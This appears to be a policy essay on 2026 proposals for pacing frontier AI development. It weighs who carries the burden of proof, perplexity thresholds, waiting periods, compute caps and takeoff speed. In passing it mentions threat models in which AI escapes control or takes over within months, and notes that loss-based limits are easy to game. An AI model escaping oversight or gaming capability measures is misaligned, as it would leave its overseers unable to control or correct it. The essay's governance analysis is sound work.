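In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for slowing down later, not to slow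 down at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability. But according to Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice.

The letter did not ask anyone to prove anything, but it concerned the ability to restrain AI development, which every burden of proof requires. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes this ability from the ability to evaluate AI's risks. A safety case depends on evaluating risks, but if no one can restrain development, a developer that fails to make its case can continue anyway.

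Governments already had some power to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged it similarly capable. But these interventions limited access to finished models, and a takeoff could begin inside a company before it released anything.

Amodei's November principles for legislation cover work inside companies. As Lifland quotes them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed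 an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.

In common-law terms, this gives companies a burden of production. The burden of persuasion seems to stay mostly with the government, which must conclude that a risk is unacceptable before it can block anything. If officials remain unsure, the training apparently goes ahead. Lifland supports the power to block but expects the decisions to be contentious because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

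Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, but otherwise it would end without the company having to show anything, much as the wait for approval of a new drug once did in the United States. annawang (2026) similarly suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer should send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model and then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. An auditor can check a date much more easily than an argument about safety. But once the time was up, the developer could still put a model that did badly in testing to work, unless another rule prevented it.

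On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Good evidence about an AI's goals would therefore not be enough to lift the limits.

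The requirement to demonstrate safeguards puts the burden of persuasion on developers more clearly than Amodei's power to block does. How much it would restrain them depends on who judges the evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies could adopt common limits, with each committing not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. A company that assessed its own safeguards would be in much the same position as CERN when it assessed its own collider. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that can move still restrains a company until it moves, but whoever decides when to move it has most of the power.

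| Proposal | What a developer must show | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | That superintelligence will be safe, and that the public wants it | Scientists and the public | The ban continues |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Governments would have tools for slowing down |
| Safety-case-based pacing | That a model won't cause harm or escape control | Outside auditors | Development halts |
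| Amodei's principles | The results of risk assessments and outside tests | A government agency | The agency may block the model if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Sufficient safeguards for the next threshold | Not settled | The developer stays below the threshold |

### A yardstick for the limits

If developers have to show safeguards at each threshold, somebody has to measure when a model reaches one. Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to each word that actually came next. Then

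loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones. Lower is better. (In practice models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which included Anthropic's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. But he objected to basing a limit on loss for three reasons. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because after pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach them to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also easy to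 game. And a company that had reached the limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used downloadable models to estimate how much these omissions matter. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to those models. Companies would also put more effort into other methods if a cap stopped them from improving pretraining, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

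This is a serious problem for a burden of proof that depends on thresholds. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, a model could become much more dangerous without its developer having to show additional safeguards. Pachocki envisaged using other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan's objections suggest that the limits would have to depend heavily on those.

### How much time the delays would buy

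Amodei called the waiting period "a control rod" for the process by which AI improves AI. The wait makes each generation take longer without reducing how much the next one improves. In that respect, it is more like a reactor's delayed neutrons than its control rods. If AI takes a year to build a better successor, a 60-day wait makes each generation take about 16% longer. If AI takes a week, the wait makes each generation take almost ten times as long. The rule therefore interferes little with a slow takeoff but greatly slows a fast one, so people can support it without first agreeing which to expect.

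That calculation assumes that research stops during the wait, but companies could continue with their best approved model, which would be only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". Lifland's estimates are similar to Gould and Bostock's: a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting group's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

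Anthropic's other delay would achieve much less on this measure. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Six weeks might be enough for useful work on both, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

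*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would have to report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the reports. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company would have to prove only how it used its chips, which is much easier to verify than safety. But the cap would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, so its supporters have to justify slowing both.

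### The case for putting the burden on restrictions

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge is that a leading company would use safety rules to protect itself from competitors. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

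Some of Amodei's proposals count against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to be able to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and as saying that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted protection would more likely ask for the opposite. Still, large companies can afford lengthy risk assessments more easily than new ones can. Such worries are a good reason to keep AI companies from writing the tests or choosing the judges, but they don't reduce the danger.

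Competition is a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no company can risk doing so alone. Every company might prefer that all of them stop, but each gains by continuing if the others continue. A law can solve this within one country, but not between countries. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, so a rule that delayed American companies by three and a half to five months could use up most of it if Chinese companies did not slow down. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies learn from American models and would have less advanced ones to copy or steal. It seems right that China would slow down, but the American lead would survive only if it slowed down a lot.

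Other critics would make the supporters of a restriction prove their case first, as Whately would a reformer. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk. A pause might mean it is never built, because AI depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last an extremely long time, since people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

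Wolajacy's argument is strongest against a ban with no end date and very weak against a 60-day wait, which would hardly make investors abandon AI. The presumption against restrictions is also weaker when an activity endangers people who never agreed to it, though someone must still show that the danger is credible. Westover thinks that recent incidents, including serious security failures at AI companies, already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. These incidents support some slowing down, but they are not evidence that superintelligence could never be safe.

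### Which proposals depend on takeoff speed

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't depend on a forecast of takeoff speed. Its signatories would object equally to an AI that nobody could control whether it arrived after ten years of gradual progress or after a month. Altman and Brockman's limits likewise concern how far AI surpasses people, not how quickly. But a developer can stop at a threshold only if it notices that it is approaching one, and in a fast takeoff a single new model might pass several at once.

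Safety cases also become less useful as progress speeds up. Suppose tests show that a model's abilities would have to double three times before it became dangerous. If its abilities double every 3.6 months, the developer has almost 11 months to prepare its next case. If they double every week, it has three weeks, which may be less time than the auditors need. Westover compares the method to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may take longer than expected to work, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

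Waiting for a warning before slowing down carries a similar risk. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted companies to prepare to slow down together if models began to build their own successors. This would work only if the companies could recognise that moment and act together before the new models had improved much further. By September Amodei wanted to slow down without waiting for it.

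Some arguments for a pause depend on takeoff being soon and fast. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests early 2028 as a possible median date for superintelligence and predicts that AI will dramatically speed up AI research in 2027. Jurkovic therefore wants a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Someone who expects the same changes to take decades could reject that deadline and still think developers should have to show safety first.

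Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual takeoff, treats smooth progress as the default but does not treat continued AI development as the default. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that developers should pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.
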